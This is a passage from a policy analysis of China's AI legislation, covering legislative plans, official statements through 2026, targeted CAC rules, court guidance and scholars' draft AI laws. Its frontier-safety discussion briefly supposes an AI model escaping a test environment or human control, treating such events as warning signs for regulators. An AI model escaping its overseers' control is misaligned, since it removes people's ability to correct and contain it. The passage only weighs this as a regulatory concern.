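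By the end of 2024, the Ministry of Science and Technology was leading the drafting and had produced a "framework draft", according to Changhao Wei's account of the next committee report. The ministry has not published this draft. The proposal that prompted the update was about state secrets and AI-driven espionage, which suggests that people expect the law to solve many different problems. A year later, the committees' reports had no meaningful update on the AI law, according to Wei's *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals* (2026).

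### What a preparatory listing commits anyone to

The category commits officials to very little. Under the Standing Committee's formula, the "relevant parties" should research and draft without delay, and the committee will arrange deliberation as circumstances permit. The formula sets no deadline and does not identify the relevant parties. By contrast, the 2024 and 2025 plans give a month for nearly every bill already under review. Wei translates the category as "backup project", which seems about right.

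The later plans show what happened to other bills in the same position. The Standing Committee named 22 bills in the preparatory category in 2024:

- 12 had moved up to first or continued review in the 2025 plan.
- Another three had moved up by the 2026 plan.
- Seven were still preparatory in 2026, including the telecommunications law and revisions to the laws on railways, lawyers and the police.

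So preparatory bills often advance, and fairly quickly, but they can also move back. The revision of the State Compensation Law was one of the 12 that moved up in 2025, but it returned to the preparatory category in 2026.

These 22 all had names, which AI legislation does not, so finance is a closer comparison. In 2024 the Standing Committee listed "comprehensive" legislation on finance as a subject for research, in the same sentence as AI. By 2025 this had become a Financial Law on the list for first review, with four agencies responsible for the draft. AI legislation could make the same move within a year if the leadership wanted it to. But a first reading might not follow promptly. The Financial Law still had not had one when the Standing Committee revised its 2026 plan in April.

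The State Council's firmer category is not very reliable either. The State Council intended to submit a social assistance law in 2023, but the Standing Committee listed it as preparatory in 2024 and for first review in 2025, and did not list it among the bills under continued review until 2026. The AI law never reached the firmer category.

### Why commentators disagree

Some commentators read plans to prepare a draft AI law as commitments to submit one. In June 2023, Global Times' *Draft AI law to be reviewed by China's top legislature* (2023) reported that the State Council would submit a draft that year. The law firm Akin Gump's *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024) made the same prediction for 2024. Both left out the word 预备 ("prepare"), and both predictions were wrong. Readers who believed them would have seen the 2025 plan as a sharper reversal than it was, because the State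 Council had dropped only a backup project.

Other disagreements come from reading only one body's plan. In 2025, the auditing firm BABL AI's *China's National People's Congress Proposes Comprehensive AI Law to Support National Development* cited the Standing Committee's preparatory listing as a sign of "early-stage legislative momentum". That listing repeated the previous year's, and the State Council had removed its named bill from its own 2025 plan. *The Evolution and Imperatives of Artificial Intelligence Governance in China*, written by lawyers for Chambers, instead described a shift away from standalone legislation and towards promoting AI's healthy development within existing law, although it added that China was still exploring a unified statute.

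The 2026 plans can be read in even more ways. Xinhua's *China outlines legislative priorities for 2026* (2026) reports that the State Council and the Standing Committee released their plans on the same day. The preface to the State Council's plan implies that a comprehensive AI law is moving faster, but the plan's project lists do not include one. The Standing Committee's plan contains nothing new on the law since 2024.

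Changes in the wording of the State Council's plan are better evidence of what the government wants, because the council's ministries are likely to do much of the drafting. The Standing Committee controls the calendar, so its plan is the better guide to timing. The unchanged sentence in that plan could not have shown the retreat of 2025, because it listed no AI bill to drop. On this reading, the government has become more interested in a comprehensive law since 2025, but the legislature has not yet scheduled one.

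### Official statements in 2026

On 9 March 2026, Zhao Leji promised more research on AI legislation, in wording that barely differed from that of 2025. *Lawmakers to focus on AI, other emerging fields* (Cao, 2025) reported that the Standing Committee had promised that year to intensify research on AI, the digital economy and big data. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (AI Safety in China, 2026) found that the only change was to give AI its own sentence.

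Three days later, the justice minister, He Rong, also spoke of research. According to Xinhua's *China to accelerate legislative research on AI, low-altitude economy* (2026), the minister promised faster research on legislation for AI and for the low-altitude economy (drones and other low-flying aircraft). But for airspace management, He Rong promised regulations that same year. AI Safety in China translated the AI pledge as "accelerate research and legislation", which is stronger than the Chinese. Caixin gives the wording as 加快研究人工智能等领域立法, which means "accelerate research on legislation in AI and other fields".

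AI Safety in China concluded in March that a comprehensive law did not look imminent and that the Standing Committee's detailed plan would be a more meaningful signal. That plan, published in May, repeated the earlier wording on AI.

The article by Wang Hongyu of the Legislative Affairs Commission, which drew attention in April, built on a keynote speech Wang gave on AI legislation at an internet law conference in Beijing in July 2024. The State Council had listed the draft law for the second time two months before the speech. MLex summarised the approach as "tailored", which could equally describe a statute designed for China's circumstances or more targeted rules.

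The statements became more definite after the State Council released its plan. In late May, vice minister of justice Wu Zeng listed comprehensive AI legislation among the government's legislative work for 2026, according to CCTV News's *我国将加快研究推进人工智能健康发展综合性立法、低空经济立法等* (2026). Wu said the government would "accelerate research on and advance" (加快研究推进) the legislation, using the word "research", which the plan had omitted weeks earlier. In July the NDRC's spokesman promised to speed up the law without mentioning research.

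Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director in the NDRC's department for innovation and high technology, gave the most detailed statement at a press conference on 3 November. According to Caixin, the NDRC will first review China's experience of governing AI, and then accelerate "foundational, comprehensive" legislation to build the main frame, or "four beams and eight pillars", of an AI legal system. At the same time, the government will improve legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and key applications, and will set safety standards and ethical norms for AI's entire life cycle.

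Wang's image of a frame weakly suggests a short basic law, though a long statute could also serve as the frame. Wang's reference to the entire life cycle also matters for frontier safety, because it could include training and testing before release, which the generative AI measures leave out. But Wang used the phrase about standards and ethical norms, most of which are not binding on their own, and gave no date for any of this work.

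It is also unclear who now leads the drafting. The science ministry was leading it in 2024, but the Ministry of Justice and the NDRC made the main public statements in 2026. The justice ministry handles much of the State Council's legislative work, so its involvement is unsurprising. The NDRC may have taken on a larger role, or it may have commented on the law only because it held press conferences on the new five-year plan.

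### Why the bill disappeared, and why the project came back

Officials have said little about why the State Council removed the bill in 2025, and their nearest explanation concerns a different law. In October that year, Wang Xiang, spokesman for the Legislative Affairs Commission, presented the amendment to the Cybersecurity Law that added the article on AI. According to CCTV News's *网络安全法拟增加促进AI安全与发展内容* (2025), Wang described it as a "small-incision" revision that also responded to the needs of AI governance. This shows that the legislature was willing to deal with AI by adding to an existing law, but not that the amendment was a replacement for the AI law.

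Xu Anbiao, a member of the Standing Committee, gave a more general reason for caution in March 2026. Xu told Global Times (2026) that AI legislation was a worldwide problem and that China needed to balance regulating the technology with supporting it.

In March 2025, two months before the State Council dropped the named bill, MLex (2025) linked the legislature's caution to industry's calls for growth and to technological rivalry with the United States. This is plausible, and it would explain why "healthy development" remained when the bill's name did not. But no official has confirmed it, and the same rivalry has continued during the project's revival. The framework draft makes it less likely that the State Council dropped the bill because work had not started, since the ministries had already begun drafting.

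Officials have given broad reasons for the law's return in 2026. He Rong spoke of encouraging innovation through better law while guarding against risks. Wu Zeng listed the AI law under promoting science and technology, alongside legislation for the low-altitude economy. Zhi Zhenfeng, one of the scholars who favour sector rules first, told Legal Daily (2026), in *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法 专家建议*, that with the new plans China was responding to the needs of the time. Zhi did not think the plans settled when a unified law should come, which would depend on how well lawmakers understood the technology, its uses in industry and the record of existing regulation.

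The change may also have come about because the State Council was carrying out two documents published in March 2026, though this is inferred from wording and dates. The premier's annual report that month included a call to improve AI governance, which AI Safety in China identifies as the first language of its kind in such a report. The new five-year plan, published at the same time, also covers AI laws, registration and security assessments. Two months later, the State Council's legislative plan used the same phrase about improving AI governance directly before its commitment to comprehensive legislation. If so, the change reflects a general push for better governance more than a fresh decision in favour of a single statute.

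If this is right, concern about catastrophic risk was probably not the main reason for the revival. AI Safety in China found only data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches named as risks in the five-year plan, and the existing rules already address these to some extent. Other officials raised broader concerns. At the March meetings the industry minister, Li Lecheng, insisted that AI must remain under human control, and in November Wang Ruomeng raised AI safety incidents around the world. Neither tied these concerns to particular duties in the planned law.

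The next evidence should come from the plans for 2027. The Standing Committee's leadership approved each of the last three annual plans in principle in December and revised it the following April. A named AI bill on the list for first review, with an agency responsible for drafting it, would be a stronger commitment than anything in the plans so far. The Standing Committee's current term ends in early 2028. Since three readings usually take at least six months, a bill would probably need its first reading by about September 2027 to pass within the term. Missing that date would leave the decision to a new legislature, but it would not end the project, because the five-year plan is only a guideline.

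## The case for continuing with targeted rules

Several Chinese scholars think China doesn't need a comprehensive AI law soon, which would make the delays to it less important. They want China to keep writing narrow rules for one technology or service at a time. Some expect a unified law to follow eventually, while others doubt that an all-encompassing law is a good idea.

### Sector rules first

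Zhi Zhenfeng made the case for this order in the July 2026 interview with Legal Daily. In Zhi's account, China first explores legislation field by field, responds quickly to specific problems, and then passes a unified AI law when the time is right. Zhi gave three reasons:

- Chinese regulators have a lot of experience with legislation that is "small, fast and agile" (小快灵), and have used it against real problems such as the misuse of facial recognition.
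- Industries use AI in very different ways, so separate rules can be more precise. A law that tries to cover everything may end up as a set of empty principles.
- Court cases, local legislation and pilot schemes give the drafters of a later national law something to learn from.

Zhi also thinks existing law leaves fewer gaps than people assume. The Civil Code and the Criminal Law already apply to AI, and the laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information add more specific duties.

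Zhi's conditions for the unified law are that lawmakers first understand the technology, its uses in industry and the record of existing rules. These conditions are sensible, but Zhi gave no test for when they had been met. After almost five years of algorithm filing, the government should know a fair amount about its own rules. Understanding how AI develops is much harder, and lawmakers could wait indefinitely for that.

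The argument about different industries is also weaker for frontier models than for most AI. A bank and a hospital need different rules on how they use AI, but they may well use the same underlying model. If that model can help someone build a weapon, it is dangerous whichever industry its developer intended it for.

In April, Zhang Linghan, a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, described the approach in similar terms in *Progressive AI regulation* (Zhang, 2026). Zhang calls the approach problem-driven, meaning that regulators respond to "concrete and observable risks, rather than hypothetical future scenarios". It is also application-oriented, because the rules focus more on how people use a technology than on its technical characteristics, and iterative, because each rule builds on the last.

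Zhang notes that the 2023 generative AI measures mainly regulate services and leave room for model development. Most frontier safety duties would apply to model development itself, so they would depart from the approach Zhang describes.

Zhang supports an AI law, and in the 2024 article *中国需要一部怎样的《人工智能法》?* ("What kind of AI law does China need?") called for one in the style of "general provisions", which lawmakers would fill out step by step. Zhang also led the team that wrote a scholars' draft law that year, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has translated. The April essay ends by describing the present approach as part of a transition to a "more comprehensive, higher-level AI legal framework". Like Zhi's views, Zhang's support using targeted rules first and passing a comprehensive law later, more than they support keeping targeted rules permanently.

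AI Safety in China describes two state media articles from the same month, which argued that "conditions are not ripe" for unified national legislation and that a systematic AI law was "not advisable". They said such a law would be too rigid for a fast-changing technology. The articles are not a reliable guide to government policy, since the State Council promised weeks later to accelerate comprehensive legislation.

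Yao Xu of Fudan University makes a similar argument in *Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Requires an Iterative Approach* (2026). Yao argues that legislation meets little resistance when people have had perhaps ten years to understand a problem, and that AI moves too quickly for this. Yao calls a comprehensive law "by no means the best path" and cites the European Union's AI Act as a warning, because Yao expects the EU to find the Act very hard to adjust. Yao would still borrow the Act's classification of AI systems by risk, and would consider reforming China's filing system.

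The European experience supports part of this argument. The European Commission's 2021 proposal had no specific duties for general-purpose models, and legislators had to add them during negotiations, after ChatGPT had come out. They managed to do so, which suggests that legislators can adapt a law to an unexpected technical development if it comes early enough in the legislative process.

Chen (2026) uses the title *Enactment, Then Obsolescence?* to pose the same worry as a question. Fear that a law will be out of date by the time it is enacted is a reason either to write it flexibly or not to write it at all.

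A more radical version of the argument is that nobody understands AI well enough to regulate it. *We don't know enough yet about AI to regulate it* (Edesess, 2026) quotes Fu Hongyu, a policy lead at Alibaba, on the "common ignorance" about where the technology is going. Taken literally, the argument would count against targeted rules too. It also comes partly from a company that develops frontier models and would have to comply with any new duties.

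### How fast the targeted rules were

The main practical advantage that supporters claim for targeted rules is speed, which can be checked against the dates in this table. The date given for each final text is when the agencies issued it; they sometimes published it a week or two later.

| Rule | First public draft | Final text | In force | Draft to final | Draft to force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
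| Algorithm recommendation | 27 August 2021 | 31 December 2021 | 1 March 2022 | 126 days | 186 days |
| Deep synthesis | 28 January 2022 | 25 November 2022 | 10 January 2023 | 301 days | 347 days |
| Generative AI | 11 April 2023 | 10 July 2023 | 15 August 2023 | 90 days | 126 days |
| Labelling of AI content | 14 September 2024 | 7 March 2025 | 1 September 2025 | 174 days | 352 days |
| AI companions | 27 December 2025 | 10 April 2026 | 15 July 2026 | 104 days | 200 days |

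The median rule was finalized about four months after its draft and took effect less than seven months after it. The AI law has been on official plans since June 2023, or about 42 months, without a public draft. In that time, the CAC could have taken all five rules from draft to taking effect one after another, which would have required about 40 months.

This comparison overstates how much faster the targeted rules are, though, because it times them from a public draft and the AI law from a line in a plan. Ministries also do months of work before they publish anything. The Personal Information Protection Law is a fairer comparison. The legislature published the first draft in October 2020 and passed the law in August 2021, ten months later, which is about as long as the deep synthesis rule took.

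Targeted rules save time mainly by avoiding the long argument before a draft exists, because fewer agencies have to agree, and on a much smaller subject. That advantage may come as much from their narrow scope as from the type of instrument. If so, a short statute covering only frontier models might also be fairly quick, provided the ministries agreed on it.

The rules also look slower when measured from the time a problem appears. The face-swapping app Zao went viral in China in late August 2019. Regulators responded quickly, requiring labels on deepfake audio and video from January 2020 under broader provisions on online media. But the dedicated deep synthesis rule took effect only in January 2023, more than three years after Zao. For generative AI, the CAC and its partner agencies issued a final text only seven months after ChatGPT launched.

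I would therefore put the realistic delay for a new frontier rule at somewhere between six months and a year after a public draft.

 

The CAC also starts new rules before finishing earlier ones. On 3 April 2026, a week before it issued the final companion rule, it published a draft on digital virtual avatars, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*.

### Statutes and courts can be targeted too

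Targeted lawmaking extends beyond ministries. In May, the vice minister of justice, Wu Zeng, praised "small-incision" and "small, fast and agile" legislation for letting the government respond quickly, CCTV News reported. Wu's examples, which included an amendment to the Food Safety Law and regulations on supplying cruise ships, were unrelated to AI. At the same briefing, Wu promised faster work on the comprehensive AI law, so the justice ministry evidently considers the two approaches compatible.

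The best statutory example of targeted AI rules is the revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law, which the Standing Committee took up in August 2026. The draft has a chapter on autonomous vehicles, according to Xinhua. The existing law assumes a human driver, and a ministry can't change a driver's statutory duties with a departmental rule. Lawmakers can change those duties in the traffic law without first agreeing on chatbots or copyright.

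The chapter also fits Zhi's point about learning from experiments. Shenzhen's regulation on intelligent vehicles took effect in 2022, and *Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China*, a paper with case studies on driving and finance, describes how rules in both fields moved from local trials to national standards. But the national statute has been slow, with the bill reaching the legislature five years after the Ministry of Public Security proposed an article on automated driving in 2021.

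Frontier models have no obvious equivalent of the traffic law, and drafters may not learn much about them from local experiments. Liaowang's *AI立法地方探路* (2026) presents local AI legislation as a way to explore more forward-looking national rules on AI safety. Yet the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026) lists drafts that Hangzhou and Xiamen opened for comment in July, and both are regulations on promoting the AI industry.

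Courts can fill some of the gaps. On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued a 24-article opinion on AI disputes, its first general guidance on the subject. The opinion relies on existing laws such as the Civil Code and the Cybersecurity Law, according to MLex's *China top court issues first AI dispute guidelines, leaves copyright questions open* (2026). Judges were already deciding such cases before then. In April 2024 the Beijing Internet Court ruled that using AI to recreate someone's identifiable voice without consent can infringe that person's rights, Newsgd reports.

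Cheng Zijiao explains the opinion's main rules in a commentary for Beijing News, *最高法为AI划红线，划出创新的确定性* (2026):

- **Liability follows control.** A company cannot escape responsibility for a copyright infringement just because AI generated the content. What it owes depends on how far it could control the risk and how much care the law expected of it.
- **Providers must act on notice.** They don't have to predict and screen every output, but they must take necessary measures once a rights holder tells them about an infringement.
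- **Victims can get early injunctions.** Someone whose face appears in a sexual deepfake can ask a court to stop it before the case is over, with evidence that the damage would otherwise be hard to repair (Article 8).
- **Withholding evidence has a cost.** If a company refuses without good reason to hand over records it holds, the court may accept the other side's account of what they contain.
- **Open-source developers get some protection.** Courts may find a developer not liable if it supplied code modules free of charge and publicly explained their functions and safety risks.

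The evidence rule could matter for frontier developers, because outsiders can rarely prove what a company knew about its model. The open-source rule gives developers a reason to disclose risks, although it may also weaken the threat of liability for companies that release models openly. It is unclear whether "code modules" would include a model's weights.

Neither rule would do much to prevent a catastrophe. Apart from issuing injunctions, courts mostly act after someone has suffered harm and sued. A developer that expects a disaster to bankrupt it anyway has little extra reason to fear damages.

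### Overlaps and gaps

Critics of the targeted approach say that it regulates some things twice and others not at all. Wang Yi of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, in *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开* (2026), attributes this to the lack of a core purpose uniting China's scattered AI provisions, and wants a dedicated AI law built around trust.

The targeted rules overlap, so a single companion chatbot may need two filings, labels under several instruments and a further safety assessment. Supporters can reply that the later rules reuse the 2022 filing system, which removes some of the duplication, and that a statute wouldn't merge the agencies. For frontier safety, duplication is the lesser problem because it takes companies time and money, which a large developer can manage.

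Gaps are a more serious problem, and they can last for years, as with copyright in training data. The 2023 measures tell developers to respect intellectual property, but the Copyright Law has no specific provision on training generative models. Zeng Lin, a lawyer interviewed by Procuratorate Daily for *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？* (2026), explains that courts can use the measures as evidence of how careful a company should have been, but not as a direct basis for deciding ownership or infringement. Three years after the measures, the Supreme People's Court also left the question of training open.

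Zeng still proposes targeted changes, which are to revise the Copyright Law and publish judicial interpretations and guiding cases. Zhi goes further and would eventually move the rules on algorithm filing, transparency and security assessment into higher-ranking legislation to give them more authority. This is quite a large concession, since filing is the main tool of the targeted approach.

For frontier models, the biggest gap is in-house development and use, which the generative AI measures exclude. Supporters of targeted rules can answer this better by looking beyond the five main rules to the AI ethics review measures that MIIT and nine other institutions finalised on 2 April 2026. According to AI Safety in China's summary, universities, research institutes and companies must set up committees that review projects before they proceed, and certain high-risk projects need a second review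 by experts. The draft had asked for committees only "where conditions permit", but the final text dropped that phrase.

Ministries can therefore regulate research that never becomes a public service. It is unclear how much this helps, because a developer can use its own committee for the first review or hire an outside service centre, and much will depend on standards that have not yet been issued.

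### Waiting for visible harm

The most important objection concerns Zhang's first feature, the preference for observable risks. Several experts raised the Collingridge dilemma in interviews with Procuratorate Daily. A new technology is easy to control, but its risks are hard to foresee. By the time the risks are clear, the technology has spread and become hard to control.

Problem-driven regulation accepts the second half of this dilemma and assumes that late correction will be manageable. That assumption is reasonable for deepfakes. A single fake can do terrible damage to its victim, but because there are many cases, regulators can learn from the early ones in time to prevent later ones. China's labelling rules developed this way, from the 2019 provisions through the deep synthesis rule to the 2025 measures. Procuratorate Daily reports that plenty of AI content still lacks labels, a problem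 regulators can detect and try to fix.

Rare catastrophes don't give regulators such a series of cases to learn from. If a model helps someone release a dangerous pathogen, the first observable harm may be the catastrophe that the rule should have prevented. Even the fastest of the five rules took four months to go from draft to taking effect, so regulators would need to act before the harm occurs rather than rely on responding quickly.

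Weng Chunlu, a doctoral researcher at the Central Party School, makes a related criticism in *从二阶防控到四阶规避* (2025). Weng uses a "Chernobyl accident" as a metaphor for the kind of disaster AI could cause, and argues that researchers have treated AI safety too much like an ordinary social risk. Weng's proposed remedies include safety thresholds, worst-case planning and systems that tolerate failures, all of which require regulators to think about scenarios that have not happened yet.

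In *中國人工智能立法* (2026), Sun Xiaoxia of Zhejiang University offers a possible reply, warning against letting "risk anxiety" drive legislation. Sun thinks people wrongly imagine bias, unemployment, privacy breaches and superintelligence all arriving together. The risks depend on the stage of the technology and on where people use it, so regulating as if all of them were already present would be excessive.

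That is a good argument against strict rules for every AI system, but not against a few duties for the most capable models, which a single catastrophic risk is enough to justify. Sun's own proposal points in this direction, since it would have the law take account of capability as well as use. Sun criticises the EU's AI Act for classifying systems mainly by use, which could leave highly autonomous ones under-regulated.

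A stronger reply is that Chinese regulators have not always waited for harm before acting. The CAC published its draft on generative AI in April 2023, when Chinese companies had barely begun to test their chatbots. Baidu opened its Ernie Bot to the general public on 31 August, about two weeks after the final measures took effect. The government therefore had a targeted rule in force before most people in China could use a domestic chatbot.

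"Observable" could also cover events short of a disaster. A regulator could act on a dangerous test result or a model's escape from a test environment, just as aviation authorities act on near misses. Procuratorate Daily opens its article with OpenAI's decision in August 2026 to slow the scaling of its models because of rising risks. The article describes a preliminary academic consensus that China should set rules in advance instead of waiting for problems, but should not adopt a single all-embracing law. A targeted rule on frontier models would be consistent with both positions.

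But regulators would have to see the warning signs, and developers have most of that information. Unless developers must test their models and report incidents, a regulator that acts only in response to problems may learn about a near miss much later or not at all. At least those two duties would have to be in place before the evidence that is supposed to trigger regulation appears.

Neither Zhi nor Zhang proposes such duties. Zhi thinks China already has a preliminary system covering the whole chain of AI risks, and wants lawmakers to focus for now on removing obstacles to development. Zhi's priorities for the next three to five years are the flow of data and computing power, stronger filing and assessment rules, clearer liability, and international governance. Of these, stronger assessment rules come closest to addressing frontier safety, but they would cover catastrophic risks only if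 regulators told developers to test for them.

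## The case for a comprehensive AI law: the scholars' drafts

Several teams of legal scholars have written out what a single AI statute might contain. Three of their drafts are long enough to count as comprehensive laws:

- A team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, led by the law scholar Zhou Hui, published its first version in August 2023 and has revised it twice.
- Zhang Linghan's team published its draft in March 2024.
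- A team at Zhejiang University published its draft on 24 September 2026 and a second version on 7 November.

A draft from Nanjing is instead a short basic law. The government is free to ignore all of these drafts, but the ministries have never published their own framework draft, so the scholars' versions are the best available evidence of what a detailed Chinese AI law might look like.

### Why the drafters want one statute

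Supporters of a comprehensive AI law mostly criticize the form of the present system. Xu Wei and Zhang Limei (2024), in *人工智能立法*, list five faults: unclear aims, an incomplete structure, no clear regulator, rigid methods and gaps in the law's territorial reach. They propose a law with a general part for all AI and special parts for particular fields. They also want clearly defined minimum safety requirements, partly to stop officials from treating every AI issue as a security issue, so supporting a comprehensive law doesn't necessarily mean supporting a strict one.

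Wang Yi would derive requirements for algorithms, data, companies and regulators from the single aim of trust. Until someone writes the detailed duties, it is hard to see what a frontier developer would do differently.

A more practical complaint is that the rules' low legal rank limits the fines and new duties the CAC can impose. Even Zhi Zhenfeng, who would write sector rules first, conceded to Legal Daily that this is a problem for filing and safety assessment.

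Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉* (2026) introduces the Zhejiang draft with three questions about liability: whether a company may train a model on an illustrator's work without permission, how far a provider is responsible when a language model gets something wrong, and how the victim of a face-swapped video can gather evidence. The Supreme People's Court had touched on all three subjects a few weeks earlier, although it left some copyright questions open.

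Support for legislation had become the mainstream view among Chinese scholars by 2024, though they still disagreed about the law's aims, structure and specific rules, according to the editor's note to a symposium in Beihang University's journal, Yang Jianjun, Zhang Linghan, Zhou Hui and colleagues' *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* (2024). The symposium is weak evidence of how widely scholars support a law, because at least seven of its eight contributors had worked on the Academy's draft or Zhang's.

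### Permits under the Academy's negative list

The Academy's first version would divide AI products and services into two groups. Those on a negative list would need a permit, and the rest would need only filing (Article 23). The English translation, DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), sets out the permit procedure in some detail. A company whose planned model was on the list would go through these steps:

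1. It applies before it begins research and development, or before it offers the product (Article 24).
2. The national AI regulator checks the application within 10 working days and can ask for missing documents.
3. Once the documents are complete, the regulator decides within 45 days, or 55 with an extension, and gives written reasons for a refusal (Article 27).
4. The permit covers a fixed period and scope. The company must apply again if technical improvements, new uses or new groups of users change the risks (Article 29).
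5. After a major security incident or repeated smaller ones, the regulator can suspend the permit, and revoke it if the problems continue (Article 28).

For companies, this would be better in one respect than today's model filing, which has no deadline and doesn't require reasons for a refusal. For frontier safety, the main attraction is the first step, because none of the five targeted rules requires permission to train a model.

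The conditions for a permit mostly concern the applicant. The company must be a Chinese legal entity with a Chinese citizen in charge, and it needs qualified staff, management systems, premises, money and an emergency plan (Article 25). Only the requirement for "safe and controllable" technical measures comes close to covering the model itself. The application must also include a security assessment report (Article 26), which makes sense for a finished product but not for a model that hasn't been trained yet. A workable version would probably need two permits, one based on the training plan and another based on test results.

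Much depends on what goes on the list, which the draft leaves to the regulator. The regulator would consider how important the AI is to the economy and society, and how much harm could follow if someone attacked, tampered with or destroyed the system, or illegally obtained and used it. The wording closely follows the Data Security Law's test for classifying data. That test works for a stolen model, or for a hijacked system that controls a power grid, but it fits badly with a model that escapes human control without any attacker. Regulators could still list such models, but the criteria would not prompt them to.

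Commentators in the 2023 DigiChina forum collected by Webster and Zhou saw the same weakness. Jason Zhou of Concordia AI said the draft was unclear about which capabilities count as high-risk and did not explain how the list would relate to the science ministry's ethics reviews. Mingli Shi warned that a long or vague list could still hold the technology back. Zhou still saw signs of concern about frontier risks in the provisions on foundation models and human control. The writer Johanna Costigan read the text almost the opposite way, praising it for dealing with current problems while Western open letters dwelt on worst-case scenarios. It is hard to say which of them was right without the list.

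Providers of AI that is not on the list would only have to file within 10 working days after launch, with a safety self-assessment (Article 44). Taken literally, this would loosen the rules for ordinary chatbots, since the CAC now requires companies to complete model filing before launch.

### The Academy's duties for foundation models

Developers of foundation models would have extra duties whether or not their models were on the list. Under Article 43 they must:

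- manage risks to national security, the public interest, individuals and the economic order;
- set up systems for managing the model and its data;
- write rules of use, and help the companies that build on the model to meet their own obligations;
- cut off companies that seriously violate the law; and
- set up an independent body "composed mainly of external members" to supervise development, and publish a social responsibility report every year.

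Qiheng Chen, another contributor to the forum, considered this a major improvement on the 2023 generative AI measures, which treat both model developers and the companies that use their models as service providers. Under the draft, a developer could not use a contract or a claim of trade secrecy to avoid helping with risk evaluation.

The oversight body is the draft's most interesting idea, because it could monitor a model during training. But the developer sets it up, and Article 43 gives it no power to demand test results or stop a training run. The draft also doesn't define a foundation model, so a university with a small one might need an outside oversight body. If regulators thought that requirement absurd, they would probably tolerate weak bodies at every developer.

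The draft's other safety provisions have gaps that matter more for frontier models than for ordinary products. Article 33 requires security testing before anyone puts AI into use or on the market, which seems to include in-house use. But the tests are meant to prevent risks "associated with network data", which hardly covers biological weapons. Article 34 requires only providers to report incidents to the government. A developer that discovers an incident must fix it and notify the companies that provide its model. If no other company provides the model and the developer offers no public service itself, nobody has to report the incident to the regulator.

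Penalties would be far higher than under the targeted rules. A serious violation could cost a company 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or 4% of the previous year's revenue, and the responsible individuals up to 1 million yuan (Article 61). Developing listed AI without a permit could also cost up to 4% of revenue (Article 63). The general penalty clause covers duties starting at Article 34, which leaves out the testing duty just before it, and the permit penalty refers to an article about answering questions from the public. These look like numbering mistakes, but if they were enacted, companies could use them to challenge penalties.

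### From the first version to the third

The second version came out on 16 April 2024. Its drafters included government advisers on AI legislation and came from 20 academies and universities and one company, according to MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024). *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.2.0* (2024) keeps the negative list and also covers open source and intellectual property. Qiheng Chen had criticised the first version for treating open-source models like all others, even though their developers may be researchers who lack the resources for continuous compliance work.

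Zhou, Cao and colleagues, in *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, went further in the same direction in June 2025. They again kept the negative list, and they describe several measures that would help companies:

- a "safe harbour" that limits liability for generative AI;
- tax incentives and third-party evaluation systems to support small and medium-sized firms; and
- incentives for open source.

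The 30 contributors include a Fu Hongyu, apparently the Alibaba policy lead who spoke of "common ignorance" about where AI is going. Drafters need people who know how the industry works, but Alibaba publishes open models and would benefit from the last of these measures.

Two other parts of the third version could help with frontier safety. The draft would protect whistleblowers, who may be the only source of information about a dangerous model that a company has not released. The benefit would depend on whether the protection covers employees who report a risk when their company has broken no rule. The draft would also require officials to assess whether new and existing legal instruments still suit the technology. This would partly address Yao Xu's worry that a comprehensive law would be hard to adjust, although an assessment does not by itself change the law.

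### Zhang Linghan's "critical AI"

The draft by Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, has 96 articles and no negative list. Developers would need a licence only where another law or administrative regulation requires one (Article 49). The draft's stricter duties apply to "critical AI", a category that resembles the "critical information infrastructure" of the Cybersecurity Law.

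Article 50 covers AI in that infrastructure, AI with a major effect on people's life, freedom or dignity, and foundation models that reach "a certain level in terms of compute, parameters, and scale of use". Other laws could add to the category. The authorities decide which systems qualify and notify their providers, which then have seven working days to register (Article 53).

Developers and providers of critical AI must have a dedicated safety department and a named person in charge (Article 52). They must assess risks at least once a year and report to the regulator (Article 54), and they need an emergency plan (Article 56). The regulator can test their systems at random and commission outside audits (Article 62). Unlike the Academy's permit conditions, these duties would give officials regular information about the system itself.

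On a strict reading, the wording on foundation models covers only those that reach the threshold for computing power, parameters *and* use. An unreleased model has no public users, so it might never qualify, however capable it is. Replacing "and" with "or" would fix this.

Article 77 applies, regardless of that threshold, to developers of general-purpose AI, which the draft defines as AI with broad cognitive capabilities that people can apply in multiple fields. The definition would cover most of today's large language models. Developers must ensure that these systems are safe and trustworthy through "value alignment and other technical means", regularly assess their safety in light of risks and capabilities, and report the results to the regulator.

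The article combines alignment, capability evaluation and reporting in one sentence, and it is the most direct frontier safety duty in any of the three drafts. It does not specify how often "regular" means, what the tests must cover or what result would require a developer to stop. Nobody yet knows how to *ensure* safety through alignment, so regulators would have to accept something less, such as evidence that a developer had used the best available methods.

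All developers and providers, including those outside the critical category, would have to assess a product's risks before offering it (Article 42). The assessment would cover bias, harm to the public and individuals, ethics review and the adequacy of protections. Companies could do the assessment themselves, without having to reach a pass mark or wait for approval, and would have to keep the report for three years.

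Under the draft, a provider of ordinary AI must pay compensation if it failed to meet its obligations, while a provider of critical AI must pay unless it can prove that it was not at fault (Article 85). Shifting the burden of proof matters because an injured outsider would struggle to show what went wrong inside a model. Courts could award punitive damages against someone who knew of a significant safety risk and did nothing (Article 89). The maximum fine, 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover, is close to the Academy's, and regulators could also ban the responsible managers from senior positions for a time (Article 82).

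Insurers would have a small role in oversight. If a developer takes out insurance, the insurer may inspect the developer's safety under the contract, recommend changes and ask for a higher premium if the developer fails to make them (Article 44). That might work for common accidents, where insurers have claims data, but they would have almost no data for pricing a catastrophe.

Developers would gain most from the provisions on training data. They could use copyrighted material without permission or payment if the use differed from the material's original purpose, did not interfere with its normal use and did not unreasonably harm the owner (Article 24). They would still have to mark the source conspicuously, which would be difficult for a training set of billions of documents.

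### Zhejiang's test of fit

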